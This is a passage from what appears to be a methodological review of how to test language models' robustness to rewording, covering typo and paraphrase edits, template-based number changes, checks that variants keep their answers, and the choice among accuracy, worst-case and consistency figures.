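HELM's edits were few, mild and fixed in advance. Using the same edits for every model makes comparisons easier, but misspellings and changes in capitalization leave sentence structure intact, so they are a weak test of how models handle rewording. Fixed tests can also leak into training data, so Zhang and colleagues call for new, unseen test sets. The *PromptBench* library added dynamic evaluation, in which software generates new problems. GPT-4 did much better than the other models on these problems but still had room to improve on tasks such as linear equations.

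The models in these studies were also much weaker than later ones. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 35.0% in HELM, far below the best models that Faghih and colleagues tested. The early results are still useful for judging the methods, but the size of the losses is weak evidence about current systems.

The early frameworks also did little to separate the effects of their edits from chance. The BoolQ contrast sets had only 70 groups of questions, so the 59.0% contrast consistency that Gardner and colleagues reported on them has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, which their results table omits. Liang and colleagues ran each HELM test three times, but they changed the worked examples in the prompt each time. Those runs show how much the choice of examples matters but do not isolate run-to-run variation, which may explain some of the failures that HELM attributed to misspellings.

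## Which variations should a test include, and how is their meaning checked?

An evaluator can change any part of the model's input, though HELM edited only the test item and PromptRobust edited only the instruction. The table groups the possible changes by the part edited, with examples based on the pen question ("A shop sells pens at three for £2. How much do 12 pens cost?").

| Part changed | Example | Correct answer |
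|---|---|---|
| Characters and words | "A shop sells pnes at three for £2. How much do 12 pens csot?" | £8 |
| Padding and format | Five quotation marks before and after the question | £8 |
| Added context | "I am a retired teacher." before the question | £8 |
| Paraphrase | "If three pens cost £2, what is the price of 12?" | £8 |
| Option order | Moving "£8" from option A to option D | £8, now under D |
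| Examples in the prompt | A worked example about bus fares instead of one about apples | £8 |
| Names | "Pencils" instead of "pens" | £8 |
| Numbers | "15 pens" instead of "12 pens" | £10 |

Tests can also reword the instruction that accompanies every item. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on thousands of reworded instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Google's Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Such effects are hard to predict from the words alone, which is a good reason to include several edits of each kind.

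Test variations have to leave some text intact. For programming tasks, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) confines typing errors to the docstring, the plain-language description of what the program should do. *Brittlebench* kept typing errors out of equations, but when its edits to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, split words in the prompt, models copied the stray spaces into their code. They produced lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. Scores collapsed, although the logic of the code was often right.

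### How realistic should the edits be?

Real typing errors depend on the keyboard layout. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduced MulTypo, a tool that generates errors based on each language's layout. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MulTypo with a tool that imitates the English of second-language speakers, for instance by leaving out articles and changing word order. They warn that neither tool reproduces what real users write.

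The strength of the edits matters as much as their type. Liu and colleagues set MulTypo's error rate at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and treat 0.7 as a stress test. By default, *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error. A drop in score at that setting is better evidence of how a model handles badly garbled text than of how it handles everyday typos.

Most tests apply one edit at a time, but a real message can combine several. To see whether separate results predict the combined one, Liu and colleagues add the points lost under each edit alone and subtract the points lost under both together. If a model loses three points to second-language grammar, five to typing errors and seven to both, the result is 3 + 5 − 7 = 1, so the combined loss is one point smaller than the sum. On benchmarks with fixed answers, combined losses were usually close to the sum or below it. This is partly to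 be expected, since a model that already fails a question because of its grammar cannot lose that question again to typing errors. Results on open-ended tasks varied more between models.

The order of the edits can also matter, as *Brittlebench* found when it tested pairs of edits on one small model. For example, a language model that paraphrases a misspelled question will probably correct the spelling, whereas adding misspellings after paraphrasing keeps both changes.

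Even a test made of realistic edits can give a misleading overall result if the edits are more or less common in the test than in real use. Suppose typing errors lower a model's score by eight points on the questions that contain them. If a quarter of users' questions contain such errors, the expected loss in use is two points. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Say It Another Way* that evaluators rarely know the real share because privacy limits their access to users' messages. They instead wrote rules for five kinds of change that linguists have described: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, a more formal style, and African American English (such as "They walking too fast"). Results for each rule can show which kinds of user a model might serve badly, but not how many such users there are.

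### Targeting the important words

An evaluator can place errors at random or aim them at the words that matter most. Random errors often land on words that have little effect on the model's output. Finding the important words by querying a large model takes a lot of computation, so *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) uses a small model to find them instead.

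They trained a small Polish classifier on each task, such as spotting unfair clauses in contracts or judging the sentiment of reviews. They then ranked the words in each text using SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. Finally, they damaged the top-ranked words with edits such as replacing letters with neighbouring keys, dropping letters, adding stray spaces and removing Polish accents, and gave the original and damaged texts to three larger models.

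They measure the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. The table gives the rates for neighbouring-key errors on two of the five datasets, averaged over different numbers of damaged words.

| Model | Cyberbullying detection | Hotel and medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 7B (a Polish model) | 45% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 5% |

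Targeting made a clear difference in tests on the small classifiers themselves. When the researchers put neighbouring-key errors in ten words chosen by SHAP, one classifier got 18.8% of its previously correct answers wrong. It got 10.6% wrong when they chose the words with a simpler ranking method, which generally did little better than random choice.

These rates are higher than the net loss of accuracy would be, because they exclude wrong answers that the edits corrected. Targeted errors also tend to change the words a human reader needs. In one negative review, the edit turned "nie polecam" ("I do not recommend") into "nie poleFXm", and a model changed its answer from negative to neutral. Chrabąszcz and colleagues limited the number of letters changed in each word, but they acknowledge that damaging key words could make a text unintelligible to people.

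Natural errors can also change the meaning, so even realistic edits need a check. In Polish, for example, leaving the accent off "kąt" (angle) produces "kat" (executioner).

### Checking that the answer survives

Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, and a member of the team read every one. The paraphrases were correct 90% of the time for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, and about 84% of the time for BIG-bench Hard (BBH), a set of harder reasoning tasks.

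The error rate depended on both the method and the benchmark. Asking the model to describe the task before writing new instructions produced the highest share of correct paraphrases of the three methods on LMENTRY (96%) but the lowest on BBH (81%). A second annotator checked 375 paraphrases and agreed with the first on 95% for LMENTRY and 92% for BBH. Two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.77 for LMENTRY and 0.49 for BBH, so even people did not fully agree on what counts as a correct paraphrase on BBH.

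Mizrahi and colleagues removed the faulty paraphrases but concluded that manual checking is unnecessary. That may be true for averages over about 200 instructions per task. If a test has only five instructions, one faulty instruction spoils a fifth of the results, because the test applies it to every item.

*Brittlebench* checks only whether the correct answer can still be found after an edit. It applies this check to the four word-level edits most likely to do damage: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 edited questions and found five failures, a pass rate of 99.8%. The failures involved splitting phrases such as "greater than", which can break the logic, and deleting words such as "of" or "to", which can make a quantity ambiguous.

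Small mechanical edits are less risky than free rewriting, but *Brittlebench*'s edits may not be fifty times safer than the LMENTRY paraphrases, because the 99.8% comes from a language model, GPT-5. Human annotators labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it. If GPT-5 passed nearly everything in that sample too, most of the other 6% were probably edits that people rejected, so the true failure rate could be several percent.

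Even a few percent of broken paraphrases can matter a great deal, depending on how the evaluator combines the variants. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and wording has no effect on it. The evaluator tests ten paraphrases of each question, and a small share of the paraphrases are broken at random. The model gets every broken one wrong. Worst-case scoring, as in HELM, gives credit for a question only if all ten answers are correct. The chance that all ten paraphrases are sound is (1 − broken share)<sup>10</sup>.

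| Share of paraphrases broken | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.2% | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| 2% | 88.2% | 73.5% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 31.4% |

If 2% of the variations are broken, the average falls by less than two points, but the worst-case score makes the model look fragile on about one question in six, even though all of that apparent fragility comes from the test.

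Automatic filters reduce the problem but don't remove it. Chataigner and colleagues collected human judgments of 4,452 paraphrases and used them to assess filters that checked whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning, sounded realistic and followed the rewriting rule. Of the paraphrases that passed the filters, people had also accepted 93% of the formal rewrites but only 43% of the switches between active and passive voice. When no paraphrase of a sentence passed, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original. This preserves the meaning but makes a model look more robust than it is, because part of the "paraphrased" test is unchanged.

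*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites questions in the styles of different imagined people. It reports a manual review of the 60 rewrites per benchmark that changed performance most, because these are the most likely to be faulty. One language model then checked whether each rewritten passage still supported the correct answers, and a second model repeated the check. The researchers used the cases where the two models disagreed to set error bars on their results, so a reader can see how far the findings depend on doubtful rewrites.

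### Do machine paraphrases make questions easier?

Language models tend to write clean, standard prose, so a model's paraphrase of a clumsy question may be easier than the original and far easier than what a hurried user would type. *Brittlebench* suggests this as a possible reason why paraphrasing by GPT-4o did so little harm in its tests. It also suggests that models may handle machine-written text more easily. Neither explanation fits GPT-5, which lost more than five points on the paraphrases.

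*MMAU-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of questions about audio recordings, provides more direct evidence. Its developers had two language models each rewrite the questions, then tested two small audio models on all three versions. Phi4-MM scored 37.5% on the original questions and 40.2% and 41.3% on the two sets of rewrites. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 43.4% on the originals and 48.2% and 48.6% on the rewrites. The developers believe the rewrites contained verbal hints that let the models guess without listening closely.

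Paraphrases written by weaker models can lower accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with about 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on science questions that small models had reworded. Small models may vary the wording more, but they may also make more mistakes, and accuracy alone cannot show which caused the drop.

The objection is therefore sound, but the size of the problem it raises is unknown. Chataigner and colleagues compared unrestricted machine paraphrases with real users' wording and found that their distributions differed. A small drop in accuracy on such paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that users' own wording doesn't lower accuracy.

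### Changing the numbers

Templates can produce variations without a paraphraser. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. The researchers added conditions to keep each problem sensible, such as requiring divisions to give whole numbers, and generated 50 versions of every question. They used software to confirm that the original values gave the original answer, and read ten versions of each template themselves. They also rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

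Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had a smaller effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason logically.

Part of the variation they reported was chance. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 sets of 100 questions differed by up to about 15 points. If a model had an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, which was Phi-3.5-mini's average, its score on a set would have a standard deviation of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or 3.8 points. Its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically be about 17 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, made this argument using confidence intervals.

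Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers were larger. The original question behind *GSM-Symbolic*'s example template gives a child 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can never reproduce the original. Using tests of simple addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B the estimated gap was only 0.8 points, and both estimates rest on a single template.

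Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole dataset and confirmed that its numbers were larger. They retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change, and for four of them the change was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers.

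They then asked the eight models to write short programs so that a computer would do the arithmetic. With programs, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. One model, phi-2, also stopped doing worse on the new versions, so it had probably struggled with calculation. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the drop than patterns learned in training. With only 100 original questions, their tests could have missed real drops in the remaining models.

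*GSM-Symbolic*'s largest drops in accuracy came from adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% on such problems, and one model's fell by more than 65%.

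Apple did not release these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) recreated the test with remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. The drop for GPT-4o was almost the same as before. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of 945. One rejected remark said that an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", which makes it unclear which price to use. On the remaining problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, and no loss was statistically distinguishable from zero.

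Broken variants therefore caused most of the apparent fragility in the recreated test. Whether the same was true of Apple's original problems remains uncertain. A second model judging the remarks kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drop disappeared under either standard. The filter may also have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. The kiwi problem itself is sound, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

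Changing a question's numbers tests something different from changing its wording, even when every version is sound. A paraphrase has the same answer as the original, so a new mistake must come from the wording or from chance. A new number creates a new problem with its own arithmetic, so the result shows how well the model handles similar questions. The effect of changing numbers also varies by language. On MGSM-Pro, a benchmark that applies the template method in nine languages, scores fell sharply in many of the languages with little training data when the digits changed.

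Templates can, however, expose memorised answers that paraphrase tests miss. A model that has memorised the answer "£8" will fail when the customer wants 15 pens. A model may also fail because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. To avoid mistaking this for memorisation, the evaluator can draw the new numbers from a range that includes the original ones, or give the model a calculator.

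## Which robustness figure should stand next to accuracy?

Once the evaluator has run every variant, each model has a grid of correct and incorrect answers, but readers want one or two numbers. Researchers have proposed many ways to summarize the grid, and the choice among them can change which model looks better.

### Six figures from the same answers

The table applies six common figures to the invented models from the first section. Under all four wordings, Model A answers questions 1 to 7 correctly and fails the other three. Model B always answers questions 1 to 4 correctly and always fails questions 9 and 10. It answers questions 5 to 8 correctly only under the original wording and one other.

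| Figure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all answers | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy under the worst wording | Lowest accuracy under any single wording | 70% | 50% |
| Spread | Highest accuracy − lowest accuracy | 0 points | 30 points |
| Worst-case accuracy | Questions correct under every wording ÷ all questions | 70% | 40% |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − (mean accuracy on rewordings ÷ accuracy on original) | 0 | 1/3 |
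| Pairwise consistency | Pairs of wordings with the same answer ÷ all pairs | 100% | 73% |

B's drop rate is one third, because its accuracy falls by that fraction, from 80% originally to an average of 53.3% on its three rewordings.

Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Four wordings make six pairs. On each of questions 5 to 8, B gives two right answers, which match each other, and two wrong ones, which match if B makes the same mistake twice. In that case, two of the six pairs match. On the other six questions all the pairs match, so B's average is (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10, or 73%. If neither model ever repeated a mistake on a question, B's consistency would be 47%, and A's would fall from 100% to 70%. An evaluator who records only whether each answer was right therefore cannot calculate consistency afterwards.

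Accuracy under the worst wording uses a single wording for the whole test, whereas worst-case accuracy uses the worst wording of each question. A single worst wording makes sense for a change that applies to the whole test, such as a new template, but little sense when every question has its own paraphrases, because "wording 3" of one question has nothing in common with "wording 3" of the next. Suppose the evaluator renumbered B's paraphrases so that the one it gets right on questions 5 to 8 was always wording 2. B would then score 80%, 80%, 40% and 40%, and its spread would grow from 30 points to 40 although none of its answers had changed. Mean accuracy would still be 60% and worst-case accuracy 40%.

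### The best instruction, the average, or both

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that different users need different figures. They studied the effect of rewording instructions on 39 tasks from the benchmarks LMENTRY, BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite. They tested 16 open models in the main experiment and four OpenAI models in a smaller one. Each LMENTRY task had about 240 valid instructions, and each BIG-bench Hard task had about 175. The researchers tried each instruction on 100 examples, which produced about 6.5 million answers. For BIG-bench Lite, they used instructions that people had written after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them.

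On 15 of the 25 LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard tasks, the researchers found two instructions that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. They reported the most extreme of the almost 20,000 pairs that 200 instructions make, so the typical disagreement is smaller. Kendall's W is more informative because it measures agreement across all the instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. The choice of instruction therefore had a large effect on how the models ranked on the simple language tasks and a moderate effect on the harder reasoning tasks.

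Mizrahi and colleagues proposed three figures:

- **Maximum performance** is the score under the best instruction. It suits a developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product and can search for a good one. They advise checking the winning instruction on new examples.
- **Average performance** is the mean over all instructions. They recommend it to companies that present a new model.
- **The combined performance score** is maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)). It is meant for choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a general chatbot.

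B has the higher maximum, at 80% to 70%, but A has the higher average and the higher combined score, at 0.70 to 0.64.

The same thing happened with real models. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. Across LMENTRY, models built on Meta's LLaMA matched those built on Google's T5 under the best instructions but tended to have lower averages, because they failed almost completely under many instructions. On most tasks in the study, the top three models under the benchmark's own instruction were not the top three by average or by maximum.

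With the published instructions, the OpenAI models also beat the estimated average in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the advantage averaged 21 points.

The combined score has problems that the two simpler figures do not. Falcon's results on the rhyming task give 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32. A model that scored 32% under every instruction would get the same combined score, though it would be far worse than Falcon for a developer who can choose the instruction and almost twice as good for users who write their own. The score can also fall when someone finds a better instruction. If a new one raised Falcon's maximum to 0.90 and left its average at 0.17, the combined score would drop to 0.24. Other researchers still merge their measures. For example, *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) combines a performance drop rate and two measures of how much a model's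 text changes into one "heuristic empirical risk". The merged score adds little for anyone who has the separate numbers, which show the trade-off directly.

### The case for the worst wording

An average covers many users, but each user asks a question in one wording and gets whatever answer that wording produces. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* that evaluators should report how badly a model can do on a clearly phrased request.

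The researchers took open-ended requests of the kind people send to assistants and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each. They checked every paraphrase and corrected it where necessary. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's response with a response of its own and estimated the probability that the model's was better, so a score of 50% means it judged the two equally good. For every request, the researchers recorded the lowest, highest and average score over the eleven wordings (the original and its ten paraphrases), then averaged each of these over all the requests. The table shows four of the seven models.

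| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.5% | 24.0% | 4.8% | 52.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |

Even users who try to write better prompts can run into a model's worst performance through no fault of their own. Cao and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the worst wording of a request in advance. The worst wording was rarely the same for different models, and the three Llama-2 models shared it on only 2% of requests. The researchers had little success predicting bad wordings from the probability the model assigned to the text or from its internal activations. They also showed models the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to the better response. Llama-2-70B chose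 correctly 59% of the time, and the other three models they asked did no better than chance.

This is a good argument for caring about the worst wording, but the worst score is hard to interpret because it depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. With one wording, Llama-2-70B's worst score is its average, 29.2%. It falls to 21.0% with two wordings, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with eleven. Cao and colleagues stopped at ten paraphrases because the decline had slowed, although the last one still lowered the score by half a point. Two worst scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of wordings.

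Chance also lowers worst-case accuracy, the kind of figure HELM reports for robustness, as the evaluator tries more wordings. If a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on any attempt, whatever the wording, its mean accuracy stays at 90% however many wordings are tried, but its worst-case accuracy is 81% with two wordings, 66% with four and 35% with ten.

Minimum scores also distinguish models less clearly than averages do. The seven models in the study had average scores between 15% and 31%, but minimum scores between 4% and 9%.

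Raising a model's worst score can lower its average. Cao and colleagues tried a form of voting, in which the model generates one response using its word probabilities averaged over all eleven wordings. Every wording then leads to the same response, so each model has a single score. For Llama-2-13B, the worst score rose from 4.8% to 17.3%, but the average fell from 24.0% to 17.3%. Llama-2-70B scored 31.4%, which was above its old average. An evaluator who reported only the worst score would recommend this method for both models and miss the drop in Llama-2-13B's average.

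### Relative drops and effect sizes

The performance drop rate, which is the share of its original score that a model loses, has to appear beside the original accuracy. The rate is popular because it is easy to explain, but a model that falls from 90% to 60% and one that falls from 30% to 20% both have a drop rate of one third, although the first has lost three times as many correct answers and is still far more useful.

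Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, identify two further faults that appear when researchers calculate the drop rate for each question and then average the rates. A question that falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 0.875, but one that rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a rate of −7, so a few improvements can outweigh many losses. If a model fails the original wording but passes some of the rewordings, the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually leave such questions out, which removes cases where rewording helped. Both faults matter little for deliberate attacks, which seldom improve an answer, and much more for ordinary variation.

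The drop rate also depends on the level of averaging. B's drop rate is one third when calculated from its overall scores, but 27% when calculated for each question and then averaged, because it is two thirds on questions 5 to 8 and zero on the others.

Ackerman and colleagues replace the drop rate with Cohen's h, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √(score on rewordings) − 2 arcsin √(score on original)

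They divide it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1. It is always defined, and a rise and a fall of the same size cancel out. The formula gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a difference is easier to detect statistically, so a fall from 100% to 80% counts about twice as much as a fall from 80% to 60%. On questions 5 to 8, B goes from 1 to 1/3, which gives −0.61. B's average over all ten questions is −0.24, a "medium" effect by the usual rule of thumb.

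The researchers also average the absolute values, ignoring whether each change was a gain or a loss. They tested seven models on three datasets with changes such as typing errors, altered capitals and paraphrases. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 37% on the original questions of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 33% on the variants. Its signed value was a negligible −0.04, but its absolute value was 0.15, close to the top of the "small" band. Scores on many questions had risen or fallen, and most of these changes had cancelled out, much as Faghih and colleagues later found with paraphrases.

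The absolute version is useful for finding hidden changes, but it is hard to interpret for two reasons. It can never be negative, so any change, even one due to chance, raises it above zero. It also counts a question that the model always fails as perfectly stable. Google's Flan-T5-XXL had one of the lowest absolute values on PopQA, 0.06, but it answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so it had few right answers to lose. Cohen's h is better than the drop rate for statistical work. For a published score, a loss in percentage points is easier to understand and has neither of the drop rate's faults.

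### NVIDIA's SCORE framework

Most of these figures come from studies with different tasks and prompts, so they are hard to compare. *SCORE*, by Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) of NVIDIA, tried to standardise the procedure. It uses large, difficult datasets with objective answers: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions and up to ten options each; 2,340 questions from AGIEval, which comes from admission tests and similar exams; and MATH, with 5,000 competition problems. Each model then goes through the following steps.

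1. It answers every question under ten prompts. Some ask for step-by-step reasoning and others don't, and the question appears at the start, middle or end.
2. It answers the multiple-choice questions again under one fixed prompt, with the options rearranged. In one run every correct answer is A, in the next every correct answer is B, and so on.
3. It answers everything five more times under the fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7, with a different random seed (the starting point for the random draws) each time.
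4. Software extracts the final answers. For MATH it checks whether two expressions are algebraically equal, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.
5. The evaluator reports the mean accuracy, the lowest and highest accuracy, and the consistency rate, which is the pairwise consistency defined above.

The formula printed in the paper counts each pair twice, so a perfectly consistent model would score 200%, but the published results use a scale with a maximum of 100%. The full procedure requires about 420,000 answers per model, compared with about 19,000 for one pass through the three datasets.

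Nalbandyan and colleagues tested nine open models. The table shows four of them on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Mean accuracy over prompts | Consistency: prompts | Consistency: option order | Consistency: seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 72.8% | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3 70B | 59.1% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.4% | 47.9% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 41.3% | 49.1% | 65.9% | 92.5% |

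A consistency rate means little unless the report includes what changed between runs. Qwen-2 7B gave the most consistent answers of the nine models when only the seed changed, although it was wrong more than half the time. Its consistency fell to 49% when the prompt changed.

The accuracy range and the consistency rate also measure different things. Across the five seeds, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro stayed between 44.1% and 46.2%, but the model gave the same answer all five times to only 38% of the questions.

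Ranges were more useful for comparing models with similar best scores. On AGIEval, Yi-1.5 34B scored 71.1% in its best run and 60.6% in its worst, while Llama-3 70B scored 72.4% and 68.8%. A company that saw only the best results might pick the smaller model to save money and then find it much more sensitive to the set-up.

On MATH, however, the consistency rate added almost nothing to accuracy, because for all nine models the overall rate was within four points of mean accuracy. Wrong answers to an open-ended mathematical problem can be almost anything, so they seldom match, and most matching pairs are probably pairs of correct answers. On a multiple-choice test, wrong answers match more often because there are few to choose from. Random guessing would give a consistency rate of about 20% with five options and 10% with ten, so consistency rates from different kinds of test are not comparable.

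When one prompt told the models that they "must reply with only a single letter", every model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AGIEval dropped sharply. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the drop curious and leave the prompt out of their overall results to avoid exaggeration. The prompt probably stopped the models from reasoning before they answered. If so, it changed the task as well as the wording, and excluding it was right. Leaving it out raises the minimum considerably, from 54.8% to 63.6% for Llama-3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro.

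In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten smaller models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and recommend reporting spread beside accuracy wherever nobody controls the prompt format. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, Mistral-7B had a spread of 50 points. Here too, most of the spread came from one prompt, which put the instruction before the sentence and asked for the answer afterwards. Accuracy was 43% with that prompt and averaged 88% with the other three. On MMLU-Pro, the same model had the smallest spread of the ten, 1.4 points, but its accuracy was only around 28%. A reader who saw only the two spreads would wrongly conclude that Mistral-7B was better suited to MMLU-Pro than to SST-2. An evaluator who reports a range should also name the prompt that produced the lowest score.

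NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* publishes accuracy ranges and consistency rates for six 2024 models. It lists a minimum of 55.2% for Llama-3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, so it appears to include the single-letter prompt that the paper leaves out. It ranks the models by average consistency, with Llama-3.1 70B first at 72.4% and Mistral Large second at 71.9%. Both have a mean accuracy of about 68% over the three datasets. Llama-3 70B is third at 69.1%, less than three points behind Mistral Large, although its mean accuracy is only 60%. A buyer who looked only at consistency would think Llama-3 70B was much closer to Mistral Large than it is.

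### Do stable errors count as robust?

Consistency is tempting to report because measuring it requires no answer key. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) rewrote benchmark problems in different instruction styles and measured how similar a model's responses stayed. Across ten models and four reasoning benchmarks, this similarity correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggest using consistency as a proxy for reliability.

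The relationship between consistency and accuracy differs with model size. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the two among models with more than 15 billion parameters. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Consistency can stand in for accuracy only among models already known to be good, and identifying those models requires an answer key.

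One solution is to count only answers that stay correct across variants of a question. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for LLM judges that decide which of two responses is better. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and gave credit only if it picked the better response both times. A judge that picks the worse response both times is consistent but earns no credit. The resulting score is worst-case accuracy, with the two orders as the variants.

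Researchers disagree about whether stable errors are better than unstable ones. Nalbandyan and colleagues would choose a model that repeats its mistakes over an equally accurate one that varies them. Li and colleagues consider a judge that is always wrong on some cases no more fit for use than an erratic one. The answer depends on how the user would find the errors. Stable errors are easier to work around if testers can find them in advance, but unstable errors are easier to detect if nobody has an answer key. Asking B each question in four wordings would show that its answers to questions 5 to 8 change with the wording, and a careful user would check them. The same procedure would not reveal A's three mistakes.

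Rewording a prompt can change the probabilities a model assigns without changing its answer. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) measure these changes with a prompt sensitivity index. They generate a response to each wording, then compare the probability of that response under the original wording and under another. They take the absolute logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, divide it by the length of the response and average over all pairs of wordings. A value of 0 means that rewording doesn't change the probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-7B scored 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for changes of template. A score of 1.12 means that changing the template typically multiplied or divided the probability of each token by about three.

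The index ignores whether the answers are correct, so a model that confidently gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of wordings, so 21 wordings require 420 comparisons per question. The index could help a developer see whether a change in training has made a model less sensitive to wording, but it is of little use to a buyer, who cannot tell from a value of 1.12 how many answers will be wrong.

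### Matching the figure to the decision

| Decision | Main figure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for a product with one fixed prompt | Accuracy under the best prompt, measured on new questions | How many prompts the developer tried |
| Estimating quality for users who write their own requests | Mean accuracy | Which kinds of variation the test included, and in what proportions |
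| Approving a use where every reasonable wording must work | Worst-case accuracy | Number of variants, share of faulty variants, repeated runs |
| Deciding how tightly to control the prompt format | Accuracy range | Mean accuracy, and the prompt behind the minimum |
| Deciding whether repeated questions can expose errors | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy, and how often the model repeats a wrong answer |

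A general benchmark report has to serve readers with all of these purposes, and mean accuracy over the variants is the best figure to put next to the original score. It is in the same units, it does not tend to fall as the evaluator adds variants, and a few faulty paraphrases change it little. However, B has the same mean, 60%, as a model that answers the same six questions correctly every time. Worst-case accuracy separates them, at 40% for B and 60% for the other model. A short report on B could read "80% on the original wording, 60% on average over four wordings, 40% correct under all four". For A, all three figures would be 70%. If the evaluator also publishes the individual answers, readers with a different decision to make can calculate any of the other figures.

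## How many wordings and repeated runs does a dependable score need?

All of these figures are estimates, because a benchmark contains only some of the possible questions, the evaluator tries only some of the wordings users might choose, and each run produces only one of the answers the model might have given. Adding questions may not reduce the uncertainty from wording, and extra runs reduce only the effect of chance. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to add questions, wordings or runs.

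### Questions and runs

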